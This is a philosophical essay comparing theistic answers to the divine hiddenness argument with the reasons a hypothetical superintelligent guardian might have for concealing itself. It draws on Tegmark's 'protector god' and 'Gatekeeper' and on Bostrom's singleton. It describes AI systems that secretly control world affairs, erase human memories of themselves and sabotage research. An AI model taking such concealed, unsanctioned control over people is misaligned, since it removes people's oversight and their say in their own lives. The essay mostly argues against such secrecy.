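# Divine Hiddenness and the Hidden AI Guardian: Which Reasons for Staying Unseen Carry Over

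## What a hidden AI guardian would be, and how to compare it with a hidden God

A concealed guardian is a superintelligence that protects or steers people while hiding its existence or its interventions. Superintelligence here means an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, and the guardian's wards are the people it protects. Nobody has built a concealed guardian, but a few writers on the future of AI have described the idea, and one of them thinks many people may like it. These writers mostly leave open why the secrecy would be right. The guardian needs a reason for it, because staying hidden rules out some ways of helping and keeps its wards from knowing what is shaping their lives.

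Philosophers of religion study a similar problem called divine hiddenness, the fact, or alleged fact, that God's existence is not evident to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* traces the complaint that God does not show himself back to ancient Hebrew writers. In 1993 the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg turned hiddenness into an argument for atheism, claiming that a perfectly loving God would not leave willing people without belief in him. Theists who answer him have to explain why a good and powerful protector would stay hidden. Such an explanation is a theodicy, an account of why a good God permits something that seems to count against his existence. Theists have proposed many, suggesting for example that people need room to form their own characters, freedom from pressure when they choose between right and wrong, or the chance to help one another towards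 the truth. Writers on AI have given at most a few pages to the secrecy of a benevolent machine, so these theodicies are the obvious place to look for reasons.

A theologian starts from an apparent silence and asks whether a loving God could be behind it. Schellenberg claims that the two are incompatible, so even a reason that God might possibly have partly answers him. But someone who proposes to build a hidden guardian, or wants to defend one, needs a reason that is true of the actual machine and the people it watches over.

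### From the undetectable singleton to the protector god

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom added that the machine's presence might be "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings" of those living under it. It could enforce a few background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and leave everything else alone.

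Bostrom made this remark to warn readers against assuming that any single world authority must be a rigid and meddling bureaucracy. He did not argue for keeping a singleton secret, and a machine could go unnoticed in daily life even if everyone knew it existed. He did give reasons for wanting a singleton at all, chiefly that it could solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that may be unsolvable in a world of independent powers. He also named the main risk, which is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad, with no rival state left to overtake it and nowhere to emigrate to.

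In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes an AI guardian that hides on purpose. It appears in one of the dozen possible futures in chapter 5, with or without superintelligence, and he calls this scenario the protector god. The AI knows and can do practically everything. It tries to maximize human happiness, but only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of being in control of their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. It monitors all human activity and makes small changes that nobody notices. Tegmark suggests that such an AI could have got rid of Hitler in the 1930s by secretly giving him a fatal stroke. It could also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would dismiss as luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. In one possible origin that Tegmark sketches, the makers of an AI named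 Prometheus cede control to it, and it eventually goes into hiding and erases what people know about it.

Tegmark's protector god hides so that people can have a sense that their lives have meaning and purpose. That sense is missing in another of his scenarios, the benevolent dictator, where everybody knows that an AI runs society, and people get food, safety and almost any experience they want. Many of them find their lives pleasant but ultimately meaningless. They see no real point in doing science, because the AI has already done it, or in working to improve their lives, because the AI will supply the improvement if they ask.

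I̶t is not obvious that hiding supplies it.

The protector god has done the science too, but its wards don't know this. If a discovery loses its point because a machine made it first, then hiding the machine leaves the discovery just as pointless and only keeps the discoverer from knowing it. If the worth of a discovery instead lies in the effort, regardless of who made it first, then the dictator's subjects could have that worth as well.

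Tegmark half concedes the point when he compares his scenario with theodicy. Some religious scholars, he notes, hold that God allows suffering because he wants to leave people some freedom. In the protector god's case the explanation is that *perceived* freedom makes people happier overall. These are different goods. Hiding can protect a feeling of control, but it cannot give anyone control, and a guardian that steers from behind the scenes takes some away. (Tegmark's AI does let people make most of their own decisions, so the feeling would not be wholly false.)

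Tegmark also describes the drawbacks of hiding. The AI lets some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would make its existence too obvious. People live with far cruder technology than the AI has discovered, because they can use only what they understand and reinvent with the help of its hints. The AI may even hold human technology back so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape detection.

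Tegmark says the hidden guardian is similar to the "Nanny AI" of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, except that the Nanny AI does not hide. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity and would block technologies that threatened its work. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away.

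The comparison is useful because it shows that protection does not require secrecy. The nanny watches and prevents disasters much as the protector god does, but it can do so in full view. Humanity's need for protection is therefore not enough to justify a guardian that hides. Goertzel's list of goals also includes a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This rule does not require the machine to announce everything it does, but a policy of secretly steering people might well violate it.

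Lincoln Cannon (2009), in *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, took the likeness to God further by combining Bostrom's undetectable machine with Bostrom's idea that our world may be a computer simulation. Bostrom had already allowed a loose analogy between simulation and religion, since whoever runs a simulation has created the world inside it, can monitor everything that happens and can override its physical laws. Cannon imagined a superintelligence that computes whole worlds, stays virtually undetectable to their inhabitants and subtly enforces the background conditions that serve its purposes. He observed that this resembles some theistic views. But Cannon's superintelligence creates the beings in its care, whereas Bostrom's and Tegmark's machines would have been built by some of the beings in theirs. Similar powers therefore do not show that God and an AI guardian would have the same reasons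 for staying hidden.

### Four things that a guardian can hide

A guardian can hide that it exists, as the protector god does. It can also let people know that it exists but hide that it watches them, refuse to say whether it will rescue them, or conceal what it has already done.

The differences matter because most reasons for hiding support only one of these. For example, *Hiddenness of God* (Dougherty and Parker, 2015) reports the theistic argument that people who are certain that God is "looking over their shoulder" may not act from the best motives. This problem comes from being watched, so a protector whom everyone knew about, but whom nobody expected to be looking, would leave people's motives as they were.

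People might know that an AI guardian exists and have no idea which rooms it monitors. God can hardly hide his watching this way. On the usual conception he knows everything, so anyone who is sure that he exists is also sure that he sees. To hide the watching, he has to hide himself. So a reason that would lead God to hide altogether might lead an AI to hide much less.

Refusing to say whether help will come requires even less concealment. A government can decline to tell banks whether it would bail them out without hiding its own existence. People could also know all about an AI and still never learn that it had acted. Tegmark's Gatekeeper is a good example. Its only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence with as little interference as possible. If researchers persisted, it might sabotage their work by discreetly erasing their memories of their progress.

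If a guardian hides its existence, its wards cannot know that it watches them or count on its help, and they will put its past interventions down to chance. A guardian could hide its watching, its willingness to help or its past interventions without hiding its existence, so complete secrecy needs the strongest defence.

### How an argument by analogy fails

Reasoning from God to an AI guardian is a form of argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Here God is the source, the AI is the target, and the further feature is a good reason to hide. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and even many resemblances may give it no support if they are the wrong ones.

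A line of British court cases shows how this happens. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who became ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The court argued that the manufacturer had a duty of reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably harm a consumer who had no chance to examine the product first. Courts later extended the principle by analogy to an engineering firm whose negligent repair work made a lift collapse, but not to the case of a workman injured by a defective crane. The crane case resembles the ginger beer case in most obvious respects, since in both somebody supplied a faulty thing and somebody else got hurt. But the workman had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects. The argument for the manufacturer's duty had depended on the consumer being unable to check the product, so it did not apply to the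 workman.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse turned this into a rule, the no-essential-difference condition. The properties and causal relations that are essential in the source must not be among the known differences between source and target. *By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha 2009) similarly requires a good analogical argument to state a clear relationship that can be generalized. In practice, one can describe what makes a reason work for God without mentioning God, and then check whether the AI and its wards fit the description.

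The check may also show that a reason for hiding fails for God but holds for the AI, because an omnipotent being could have secured the same good without hiding, while a machine with fewer options might not.

### Four questions for any hidden protector

Four questions put this check into a form that fits any protector who hides, divine or not.

1. What good do the defenders of hiding want it to protect?
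2. Does hiding in fact protect that good?
3. Could the protector secure the same good openly?
4. What must be true of the protector for the reason to hold?

The first question needs a precise answer because feeling free is easily confused with being free, and the two require different things. The second often depends on evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on God, but psychologists and economists can study what people do when they believe someone is watching over them.

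Critics of the theistic reasons focus most on the third question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they reply that people could enjoy the goods in question within a developing, conscious relationship with God, or that such a relationship is worth more than those goods. The first reply applies readily to machines. If an open guardian could secure the same good without greater downsides, that good would not be a reason to hide.

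The differences between God and an AI become relevant at the fourth question. Defenders of theism need not rely on one reason, since several partial explanations may together explain what none of them explains alone. A defender of a hidden guardian could say the same. But a reason that is false of the guardian adds nothing to the combined explanation, so it still makes sense to examine the reasons one at a time.

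Tegmark's own comparison for the protector god is a good first test case. He cites the film *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and his fellow codebreakers at Bletchley Park know in advance about German submarine attacks on Allied convoys. They act on only a fraction of the warnings, so as not to reveal that they can read German messages. The good at stake is their continued ability to read those messages. Hiding protects it because the Germans would change their codes if they found out, and for the same reason the codebreakers could not protect it openly. They must also keep the secret from the sailors, who are the wards in this story, in case word reaches the Germans.

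The codebreakers' reason holds only for a protector with an enemy who could take its advantage away, and neither an essentially omnipotent AI nor God has such an enemy. The comparison explains why a protector that has already decided on secrecy would let some ships sink, but not why it should want secrecy. An AI could have the same reason only if it were weak enough for somebody to stop it. If the people likely to try were the ones it protects, it would be hiding from them as an enemy, as the codebreakers hid from the German navy.

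## A loving God who leaves willing people without belief

Unlike the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, God has no enemy to hide from, and if he is all-powerful he has plenty of ways to make himself known. Schellenberg argues that a God who is also perfectly loving would never leave a willing person without the belief that he exists. Some willing people do lack this belief, so Schellenberg concludes that there is no God.

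He uses "hiddenness" nonliterally, to mean only that at least one person, through no fault of her own, does not believe that God exists, as Weidner explains in *Divine Hiddenness*. Older complaints were about literal hiddenness. The mystic John of the Cross, known for the idea of a "dark night of the soul", apparently took God's existence for granted and wrote about God's mysterious ways with those who seek him. A 2015 Oxford University Press blog article contrasts him with Mother Teresa, whose own long dark night seems to have included doubts about whether God existed.

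A concealed guardian would literally be hiding, because it would exist and keep itself out of sight. So one could use the argument against it in two ways. One could take the lack of any sign of a guardian as evidence that there is none, or suppose that the guardian exists and object to its hiding.

### From blameless to nonresistant nonbelief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the argument of Schellenberg's 1993 book, *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason*, to two premises and a conclusion. In slightly different words:

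1. Some people could relate personally to God and yet, without being at fault, do not believe in him.
2. If there were an unsurpassably great personal God, there would be no such people.
3. So there is no such God.

Schellenberg supported the second premise in three steps. An unsurpassably great personal God would be unsurpassably loving. Such a God would ensure that everyone capable of relating to him could do so at any time just by choosing to, unless they had shut themselves off from him through their own fault. Nobody can choose to relate to God without believing that he exists.

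The mention of fault let critics argue that nonbelievers are to blame for their nonbelief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence* describes Douglas Henry's objection that anyone aware of the question of God's existence should see how important it is and look for evidence. He argues that few nonbelievers, if any, have looked hard enough, so few of them are reasonable in their nonbelief. Schellenberg replies that people can neglect the question without opposing God. They may have other priorities, or be unable to tell that their search was inadequate. A student who puts the question off for ten years because she is busy may well be at fault, but she has not tried to keep God out of her life, and a loving parent stays reachable even when a child has been lazy about writing home.

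In *What Divine Hiddenness Reveals*, Schellenberg (2008) explains that he had meant blamelessness only as an easy way to establish that someone is not resisting God, but readers had taken it for a requirement. By 2015 he was calling the focus on blame a mistake. Later versions of his argument concern nonresistant nonbelief, which is lack of belief in God in someone who is able to relate to God and has done nothing to shut God out. Resistance takes more than a failure to investigate. The resister wants to live without regard to God's view and acts on that wish, for instance by investigating carelessly or by letting herself drift away from anywhere she might meet convincing evidence.

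With this change, and without the technical phrasing, the 2015 argument runs:

1. If God exists, he perfectly loves every finite person there is.
2. If he perfectly loves them, he is always open to a conscious, two-way and positively meaningful relationship with each one who is capable of it.
3. If he is always open in this way, no capable person ever lacks belief in him without resisting him.
4. At least one capable person does, or once did.
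5. So God does not exist.

Schellenberg regards the first three premises as necessary truths that follow from the meanings of "God", "love" and "relationship". Only the fourth is about how the world actually is, and one nonresistant nonbeliever anywhere in history would make it true. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

The word "always" in the second premise also matters. A theist might say that God can reveal himself to everyone in a happy afterlife, so a few decades without him do little harm. In a chapter also called *Divine Hiddenness*, Schellenberg answers that love by its nature involves staying open to the people one loves, and that a temporary closure conflicts with this as much as a permanent one. He adds that he never claimed those decades are deeply bad for anyone.

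### From love to openness, and from openness to belief

The argument depends mostly on the step from love to openness. Schellenberg thinks a loving God would care about people's well-being and also seek a relationship with them, because love values a relationship for its own sake as well as for the good it does. Benevolence alone doesn't require this, since someone can donate anonymously to people he has no wish to meet. The Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2018) describes this view of love as the neglected idea behind his argument.

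Openness in Schellenberg's sense requires only that God not do anything, or leave anything undone, that would make a relationship unavailable to a person who tried to have one. God need not pursue anyone or force himself on people who would rather be left alone. Schellenberg compares this with how a loving mother or friend behaves. She may stand aside for a while, or even withdraw to make a point, but she would not put all contact out of the other's reach. People sometimes lose touch because they cannot help it, but an all-powerful God would not have that excuse.

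A conscious relationship with God requires belief that he exists. Both parties to such a relationship recognize that they are in it, and a woman who does not believe in his existence cannot do that. She cannot thank him or feel forgiven by him. Belief is also involuntary, in the sense that people cannot make themselves believe something at a given moment just by trying. So if God leaves her without belief, he has made the relationship unavailable to her and was not open to it.

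Schellenberg suggests that God could give people inner experiences of his presence and adjust the strength of those experiences to each person's needs. This would not require a public sign, such as writing his name in the stars, and people would still be free to ignore him.

### Who the nonresistant nonbelievers are

Schellenberg distinguishes four kinds of people who seem to lack belief without resisting it: former believers, lifelong seekers, converts to religions without a God, and people who have never encountered the idea of God. Some of the former believers were happy in their faith, lost it when they examined the evidence honestly, and badly want it back. He remarks that if they resist anything, they resist the loss of their belief.

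His examples of people without the idea of God include prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and the Chinese from the beginning of their history until the Christian Middle Ages. Their lack of belief is harder to explain away than the doubters' because nobody can resist a being they have no conception of, whereas a theist may suspect that a modern agnostic has some hidden motive for keeping God at a distance.

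Some theologians deny that there are any innocent nonbelievers. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist, blamed nonbelief on a "dreadful stupidity of mind", and John Calvin held that everyone has a natural sense of the divine, which sin can impair. Such faults could explain why some people lack belief in God, but it is hard to accept that they explain every case, because an entire ancient civilization would have to share the same fault as a grieving ex-believer who prays for her faith to return.

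### Saudi Arabia and Thailand

*Divine hiddenness and the demographics of theism* (Maitzen, 2006) makes a different argument, comparing whole countries rather than individuals. Saudi Arabia, with some 26 million people, was at least 95 per cent Muslim and therefore at least 95 per cent theistic. Thailand, with about 65 million, was 95 per cent Buddhist and therefore at most 5 per cent theistic. The populations come from the CIA World Factbook of 2004. Maitzen infers belief from religious affiliation, but he needs the percentages to be only roughly right. On these figures, people in Thailand lack belief in God about twenty times as often as people in Saudi Arabia do.

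Maitzen then considers theists' explanations for nonbelief, some of which blame the nonbeliever while others credit God with a good purpose. Theists suggest that some people may be too presumptuous for a proper relationship with God, may obey him only from fear of punishment, or may first need to feel the wretchedness of life without him. People surely differ in these ways, but there is no reason to think that Thais are twenty times as presumptuous as Saudis. He compares such traits to the ability to hear, which varies greatly between individuals, though no country has a population that is nearly all deaf. But if culture and politics alone determine where belief in God spreads, we would expect large clusters.

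Maitzen's argument differs from Schellenberg's in subject and also makes a weaker claim. Maitzen argues that the clusters are easier to explain without God, not that they are incompatible with him. Anderson and Russell (2021), in *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence*, state the principle behind such arguments. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, as smoke is more probable when there is a fire. They think this is the more promising way to argue from hiddenness. Attempts to prove that God and evil are incompatible have turned out to have gaps, and Anderson and Russell have a hunch that a strict proof from hiddenness would too.

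A theist might explain the clusters by appealing to the value of religious diversity, but that would lead us to expect diversity within Saudi Arabia and within Thailand too, and Maitzen points out that there is very little. Max Baker-Hytch offers a more promising reply, that God may want people to depend on one another for what they know. If people learn about God mainly from their neighbours, belief will be common in some places and rare in others. *Divine hiddenness, the demographics of theism and mutual epistemic dependence* argues that this reply is incomplete at best and at worst depends on a mistake about what is possible. It is also unclear why the dependence has to extend to belief that God exists, which people need before they can begin a relationship with him. God could give everyone a basic awareness that he exists and leave them to learn everything else about him from each other.

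### A mother, a grandparent and a surgeon

Schellenberg draws his examples of love from mothers, husbands, brothers and friends. Several critics ask whether perfect love must resemble theirs. It might be more like a grandparent's love for distant descendants, or a benevolent reconstructive surgeon's care for a patient. If the greatest human good is to be virtuous and to look after other creatures and the environment, then a God who put this good within everyone's reach would have done all his love required, even if many people never heard of him.

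Schellenberg suspects that such pictures appeal to us for bad reasons. People have long thought of God as male and have excused fathers for being distant. Theologians, who start by accepting that God exists, have also had to describe a God who fits the world as it is. Schellenberg may be right about why these pictures appeal to us, but that doesn't show that they are false.

The grandparent and the surgeon keep their distance for different reasons. A grandparent does not know her distant descendants because she will die before most of them are born. Without that obstacle, she would presumably like to meet them, so her love is much like a mother's, and God faces no such obstacle. The surgeon, even with unlimited time, could give his patients excellent care without wanting to know any of them personally. But he feels only benevolence for them, and many believers would be dismayed to learn that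 God felt nothing warmer. A theist can therefore use the surgeon model to avoid Schellenberg's conclusion if she accepts a God who is less warm than the one most churches preach.

Jeff Jordan has another reply. He proposes that God loves everyone but loves some people more than others, and so does not seek the same relationship with each. God would then not need to be always open to a relationship with every person. But this fits badly with Maitzen's figures, because together they suggest that God loves Saudis more than Thais.

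### Whether a relationship needs belief

Other critics accept that God would always be open to a relationship but deny that this requires God to give people belief. A person might pray while only hoping that God exists, or thinking it likely enough to act on. Human relationships can begin like this. Somebody might answer letters from a stranger she half suspects is a hoax, and come to know him well before the suspicion fully goes away.

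Sameer Yadav goes further and describes a relationship in which people need not think about God at all. In Yadav's account, God makes people in his image and invites them, through the beauty and goodness of creation, to care for the world as he does. Those who respond share in God's mind and will, even if they would sincerely deny that he exists.

Schellenberg answers that he meant an explicit, two-way relationship, and that a perfectly loving God would not settle for a second-best one. This reply is somewhat convincing against Yadav, whose nonbelievers are related to God without knowing it, much as someone may carry on the work of a benefactor she has never heard of. It is less convincing against the appeal to hope, because the letter-writer's relationship is conscious and goes both ways, and it might become a very good one.

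But hope can't substitute for belief in people who have never met the idea of God, because they don't hope that he exists either. So Schellenberg can restate his argument in terms of people who are capable and willing but have neither belief nor any of its proposed substitutes, and he can give examples. Maitzen makes a similar point about the view that everyone who tries to live morally believes in God "implicitly". If implicit belief is an adequate substitute, he asks, why do entire countries have to make do with it while others have explicit belief?

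### A God who is not part of the world

The replies so far have assumed that God's love is enough like human love for us to draw conclusions from it. Many classical theists would question this. They think God is transcendent, meaning roughly that he lies beyond the categories people use to describe everything else. On the most extreme version of this view, God is neither personal nor impersonal and neither loving nor unloving. On that version, Schellenberg's first premise is false. But Schellenberg is arguing against the existence of a personal God, which he takes to be the God theists generally have in mind. Someone who gives up belief in that God to escape the argument has accepted most of his conclusion.

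The philosopher Michael Rea has a more moderate version. He suggests that God's transcendence and personality, as well as his love, may affect how open he would be. If so, we cannot conclude from perfect love alone, as Schellenberg does, that God would always be available. This weakens Schellenberg's claim to have found a necessary truth, but it doesn't explain why a transcendent God would be less available. The uncertainty is also awkward for believers, who usually want to say quite a lot about what God's love leads him to do. Such claims become harder to make if God's nature is so far beyond ours that his love need not lead him to let people know he exists.

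Engelland (2026) argues in *Is There Good Reason 'God' Is Hidden?* that God is hidden because he is the creator. Human experience and thought deal with things in the world, so whatever causes the whole world to exist naturally eludes them. People can still refer to God through his effects, just as a reader can refer to an unknown writer as whoever caused the text to exist. Understanding God is somewhat like trying to work out Shakespeare's mind from the lines of *Julius Caesar*.

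The comparison explains why nobody should expect to come across God as an object in the world, just as nobody expects to find Shakespeare among the senators. But an author can put his name on the title page, and a creator who is not an item in the world could still produce effects in it that leave willing people in no doubt about him. The inner experiences that Schellenberg suggests would be such effects. Engelland himself thinks that people can identify God, come to understand him and find confirmation in the joy of praising him. His account also applies equally to everyone, since God is as much the creator of Thailand as of Saudi Arabia. It may therefore explain why God is hard to know, but it doesn't explain why so many willing people know nothing of him while others have no doubts.

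### Is the silence evidence against an AI guardian?

Nobody today has a conscious relationship with a superintelligent guardian. If Schellenberg's reasoning worked for machines, that would show that no such guardian exists.

Schellenberg's argument doesn't carry over to a hidden AI guardian, because its first two premises have no counterpart. Schellenberg can say that God is perfectly loving because he defines God as the greatest possible person. A concealed guardian need not love anyone, since its makers might have given it a concern only for human survival. Tegmark's protector god wants people to be happy and to feel in control of their lives, but Tegmark never suggests that it wants to know them.

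A guardian that hides its existence from willing people cannot love them in Schellenberg's sense, because it keeps a relationship out of their reach. So if somebody claimed that a machine was watching over us, longed for a personal bond with every human being and could tell us so, its silence would be a good reason to disbelieve the claim. The silence is not evidence against a machine that only protects us. By Anderson and Russell's principle, it would be evidence only if it were less probable with the guardian than without one, and a competent machine that wanted to stay hidden would produce the same silence as no machine at all.

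### What a protector without love still owes

Suppose instead that the guardian exists and one of its wards finds out and objects. She cannot simply borrow Schellenberg's argument. He insists that it depends only on hiddenness being incompatible with love, not on its being bad for anyone, and this guardian never professed love. To have a complaint, she needs to name something the guardian owes her and has withheld.

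Companionship is not a good candidate. A surgeon who never becomes his patient's friend has not wronged her. But a surgeon does ordinarily tell a conscious patient what the operation is for, and he lets her refuse it. If he operated on her in secret, he would do her wrong even if the operation went well. The surgeon model therefore works quite differently for the two protectors. For God it lightens the demand, because it removes the duty to be close. When we apply it to a machine that never had that duty, it brings in a duty to tell people what is happening to them. (A theist can reply that a creator has rights over his creatures that no surgeon has over his patients. An AI that people built could hardly say the same.)

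Schellenberg's idea of openness is still useful here if we replace openness to a relationship with openness to being asked for help, objected to, and refused. A guardian is open in this reduced sense if nothing it does or fails to do prevents its wards from doing these things. His step from openness to belief then carries over almost unchanged, since people can hardly object to a guardian they do not believe in.

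The loophole about hope also carries over. A woman who suspects that she has a guardian could say aloud that she wants it to leave her alone, and a machine that monitors everything could hear her and comply. But this helps only people who have thought of the possibility. The rest are in the position of Schellenberg's hunter-gatherers, and a guardian that wanted to respect their refusals would first have to let them know about the protection they could refuse.

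How much this matters depends on what the guardian does. If it only deflects asteroids, there is little its wards would want to refuse, but if it chooses their political leaders or plants ideas in their minds while they sleep, its silence deprives them of a say in their own lives.

Maitzen's argument suggests a further objection about who gets to know. A reason for hiding that rests on human nature applies to everyone, so it cannot justify a guardian that hides from most people but not from its makers or the officials of one government. Tegmark's Prometheus avoids this objection when it erases everyone's knowledge of it. A guardian that kept a circle of confidants would need to explain how they differ from its other wards, and it could not just say that they learned of it first, because that has nothing to do with the wards' good.

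### Why transcendence does not excuse a machine

Engelland's explanation does not apply to an AI. An AI runs on physical hardware and draws power, and it would have come into existence long after the people it protects, so nothing about its place in reality makes it elusive. If people cannot find it, it has taken steps to prevent them, and it could reveal itself by sending a message.

Cannon's superintelligence, which computes whole worlds and stays undetectable to their inhabitants, chooses to stay silent as much as a machine in the next building would. It looks like an exception because it is the source of the inhabitants' world and not an item in it, so they could never discover its hardware by exploring. But it could still write whatever it liked into that world.

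The appeal to a nature beyond our understanding may seem to fit an AI better, since a superintelligence might think in ways that nobody could follow. But people can know that something exists without understanding how it thinks. A machine with incomprehensible plans could still announce that it exists and that its plans are incomprehensible. (Whether it might have good reasons for silence that we are unable to grasp is a separate matter, and theists who say this of God are called sceptical theists.)

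Finally, Rea suggests that love for us is not the only thing that determines how God acts. An AI might likewise have aims besides its wards' welfare, and those might lead it to hide. This could well explain its behaviour, but it is a poor defence, because the guardian would be hiding from people for the sake of something other than them. A theist can hold that God's nature is supremely good, so whatever flows from it is good too. We can't assume the same of an AI, which has whatever aims its makers managed to give it.

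### The four questions

Theists who reply from transcendence do not name a good that hiding is meant to protect. On Engelland's account, God is hidden because of what he is, not to achieve anything, so the second question, whether hiding protects the good, does not arise. Other theists do name goods, and Schellenberg lists several, including moral freedom, the cultivation of character, cooperation with others and a deeper spiritual maturity.

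Schellenberg answers the third question, whether the protector could secure the good openly, in the same way for every good on the list. In a world where everyone who does not resist God believes in him, a believer might become arrogant or need a test of her courage. God could then withdraw from her *within* the relationship. She would still have evidence that he exists, but she would no longer feel his presence and might feel abandoned, as in the dark night of the soul. Schellenberg thinks this kind of withdrawal would produce every good that theists expect from leaving people in doubt, without God having to shut anyone out.

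An AI could likewise tell people that it exists, then stay silent for years and leave them to solve their problems without it. Anyone who wants to justify complete secrecy has to find a good that disclosure followed by silence would not achieve.

The fourth question is what must be true of the guardian. The replies from transcendence require it to lie outside the world or beyond the reach of our concepts, and either to be unable to make itself known to willing people or to have some reason not to. An AI in our world meets none of these conditions, except that it might perhaps have a reason to stay hidden. That reason would have to involve a good that depends on people believing that nobody is there. A guardian that withdrew openly could not provide this good, because people who knew it had only gone quiet might still count on it to come back before the worst happened.

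## Hick's God, who keeps his distance so that people can grow

The British philosopher John Hick (1922–2012) proposed a good of this kind. He thought people can become selves in their own right, and come to love God freely, only if they start out in a world where they might well conclude that there is no God. He developed the theory of religious knowledge behind this view in *Faith and Knowledge* (1957). He set out the theodicy itself, which philosophers call the soul-making theodicy, in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), also published in Portuguese as *O mal e o Deus do amor* (Hick, 2018). Soul-making is the growth of moral and spiritual character through a person's own choices in a difficult world.

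### Why God would start with immature people

Most Western churches took their account of evil from Augustine, who taught that God made people innocent and that they fell through their own fault. Hick preferred an older idea, which he found in Irenaeus, a second-century bishop. On this view, God made people immature, and their perfection lies in the future. They began as clever social animals with some sense of right and wrong, and God means them to become good through a long series of free decisions.

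An obvious objection is that God could have skipped the long process of growth. In 1955 the philosophers Antony Flew and J. L. Mackie each argued that an all-powerful God could have made people who always freely choose what is right. Mackie reasoned that if someone can freely choose the good once, there is no contradiction in her doing so every time, or in her having a nature that leads her to do so. On his view, God can make anything that involves no contradiction. Ninian Smart answered that we could hardly call such people good, because they would feel no fear and nothing would tempt them. Hick thought this answer weaker than it looks, because God could have given people real temptations along with enough strength to resist every one.

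So Hick granted Mackie's conclusion and looked for reasons why God would not want to make people this way. Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, separates Hick's explanation of why God made people morally immature from his explanation of why God keeps them unaware of him. Hick explained the immaturity by holding that goodness someone has built up through "right decisions in situations of challenge and temptation" is worth more in itself than goodness a creator installed. He admitted that he could not prove this, and called it a basic value judgement that he hoped other people would share.

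Hick's God keeps people unaware of him so that they can love him freely. He wants a relationship with people as well as good behaviour among them, and he cannot build that relationship into them. Hick compares a God who makes people love him with a hypnotist who makes a patient trust him by suggestion. The patient may feel that the trust is entirely her own, but the hypnotist knows he caused it and cannot value it as he would trust that she gave freely. *Evaluating Hick’s idea of Epistemic Distance*, on the teaching site Peped, quotes Hick as saying that there would be something "inauthentic about the resulting trust, love, or service".

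### From an infinite God to epistemic distance

A God who declines to install love might still let everybody know that he exists. To get from free love to hiding, Hick needs a further argument about how a finite creature can be a self at all beside an infinite creator. It runs roughly like this:

1. People can come to God freely only if they have some independence from him.
2. They depend on him for their existence and for every power they have, so they do not start out independent, as two neighbours do.
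3. He is present everywhere, so they cannot gain independence by being physically far away from him.
4. The only distance left is a distance in knowledge.
5. So God puts people in a world that looks, at least to some degree, as if he did not exist.

Hick calls God's distance from people "epistemic distance." People can see everything around them as godless, and nothing forces them to be aware of God the way walking into a wall forces them to be aware of the wall.

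He thinks this describes our own situation, since humans emerged from evolution with their attention on a hostile environment and only dim notions of a creator. He also reads the story of Eden this way. In his reading, the serpent is the first scientist because it treats the forbidden tree like any other tree, and eating the fruit is an experiment in regarding the world as an independent order with its own laws. Hick accepts that God's distance makes moral evil close to certain, because people who do not yet know God will almost inevitably organize their lives around themselves and compete with one another.

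Much depends on whether a distance in knowledge really is the only distance left. Hick supports this by describing the alternative. People whom God created directly in his presence would be conscious from the start of a limitless power, goodness and wisdom "towering above" them. Hemmingsen takes him to mean that they would end up as mere extensions of God's will, with no standpoint of their own from which to accept or refuse him. (This is a different worry from the fear of punishment, which other writers think would destroy moral choice.)

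### Faith as a way of reading the world

Hick thinks faith lets people reach a God who keeps his distance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*, he understands faith as "experiencing-as". He thinks all experience involves interpretation, and religious faith adds another layer of it. He rejects the traditional idea that faith is assent to a set of propositions.

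Suppose a woman finds a stranger lying in the road. She sees a body and also, without inferring it, somebody who needs her help. A religious woman may see the same stranger as someone God has put in her way. She has no more evidence than the first woman, but she sees the whole situation differently.

Hick illustrates the ambiguity of the world with a parable about two men traveling the same road. One believes it leads to a Celestial City and treats the hardships as preparation, while the other believes it leads nowhere and finds no larger meaning in them. They expect the same things around each bend and disagree only about where the road ends. When they turn the last corner, they will find out which of them was right.

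On this view, the world both veils and reveals God. Hick says that people who are willing to live as creatures of a God who claims their worship and obedience can come to recognize signs of him all around them. His God therefore leaves evidence that a person can interpret either way. A guardian that removed every trace of itself would leave no such evidence, so even people willing to recognize it could not find it.

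### A hard world and an unseen maker

The claim that people can grow only if their maker is unseen gives God a reason to hide. Readers of Hick often confuse it with the claim that growth requires a hard world, which gives God no such reason.

Hick makes the claim about a hard world on its own in his 1963 textbook, in a passage that a teaching site reprints as *John Hick on soul-making* (2012). He imagines a paradise where nobody can come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, and a falling child floats to the ground. Nobody there could be brave or generous, since nothing would be at stake. But God wouldn't have to hide for any of this to be true. He could make himself known to everyone and still leave the world dangerous, or stay hidden and make it painless.

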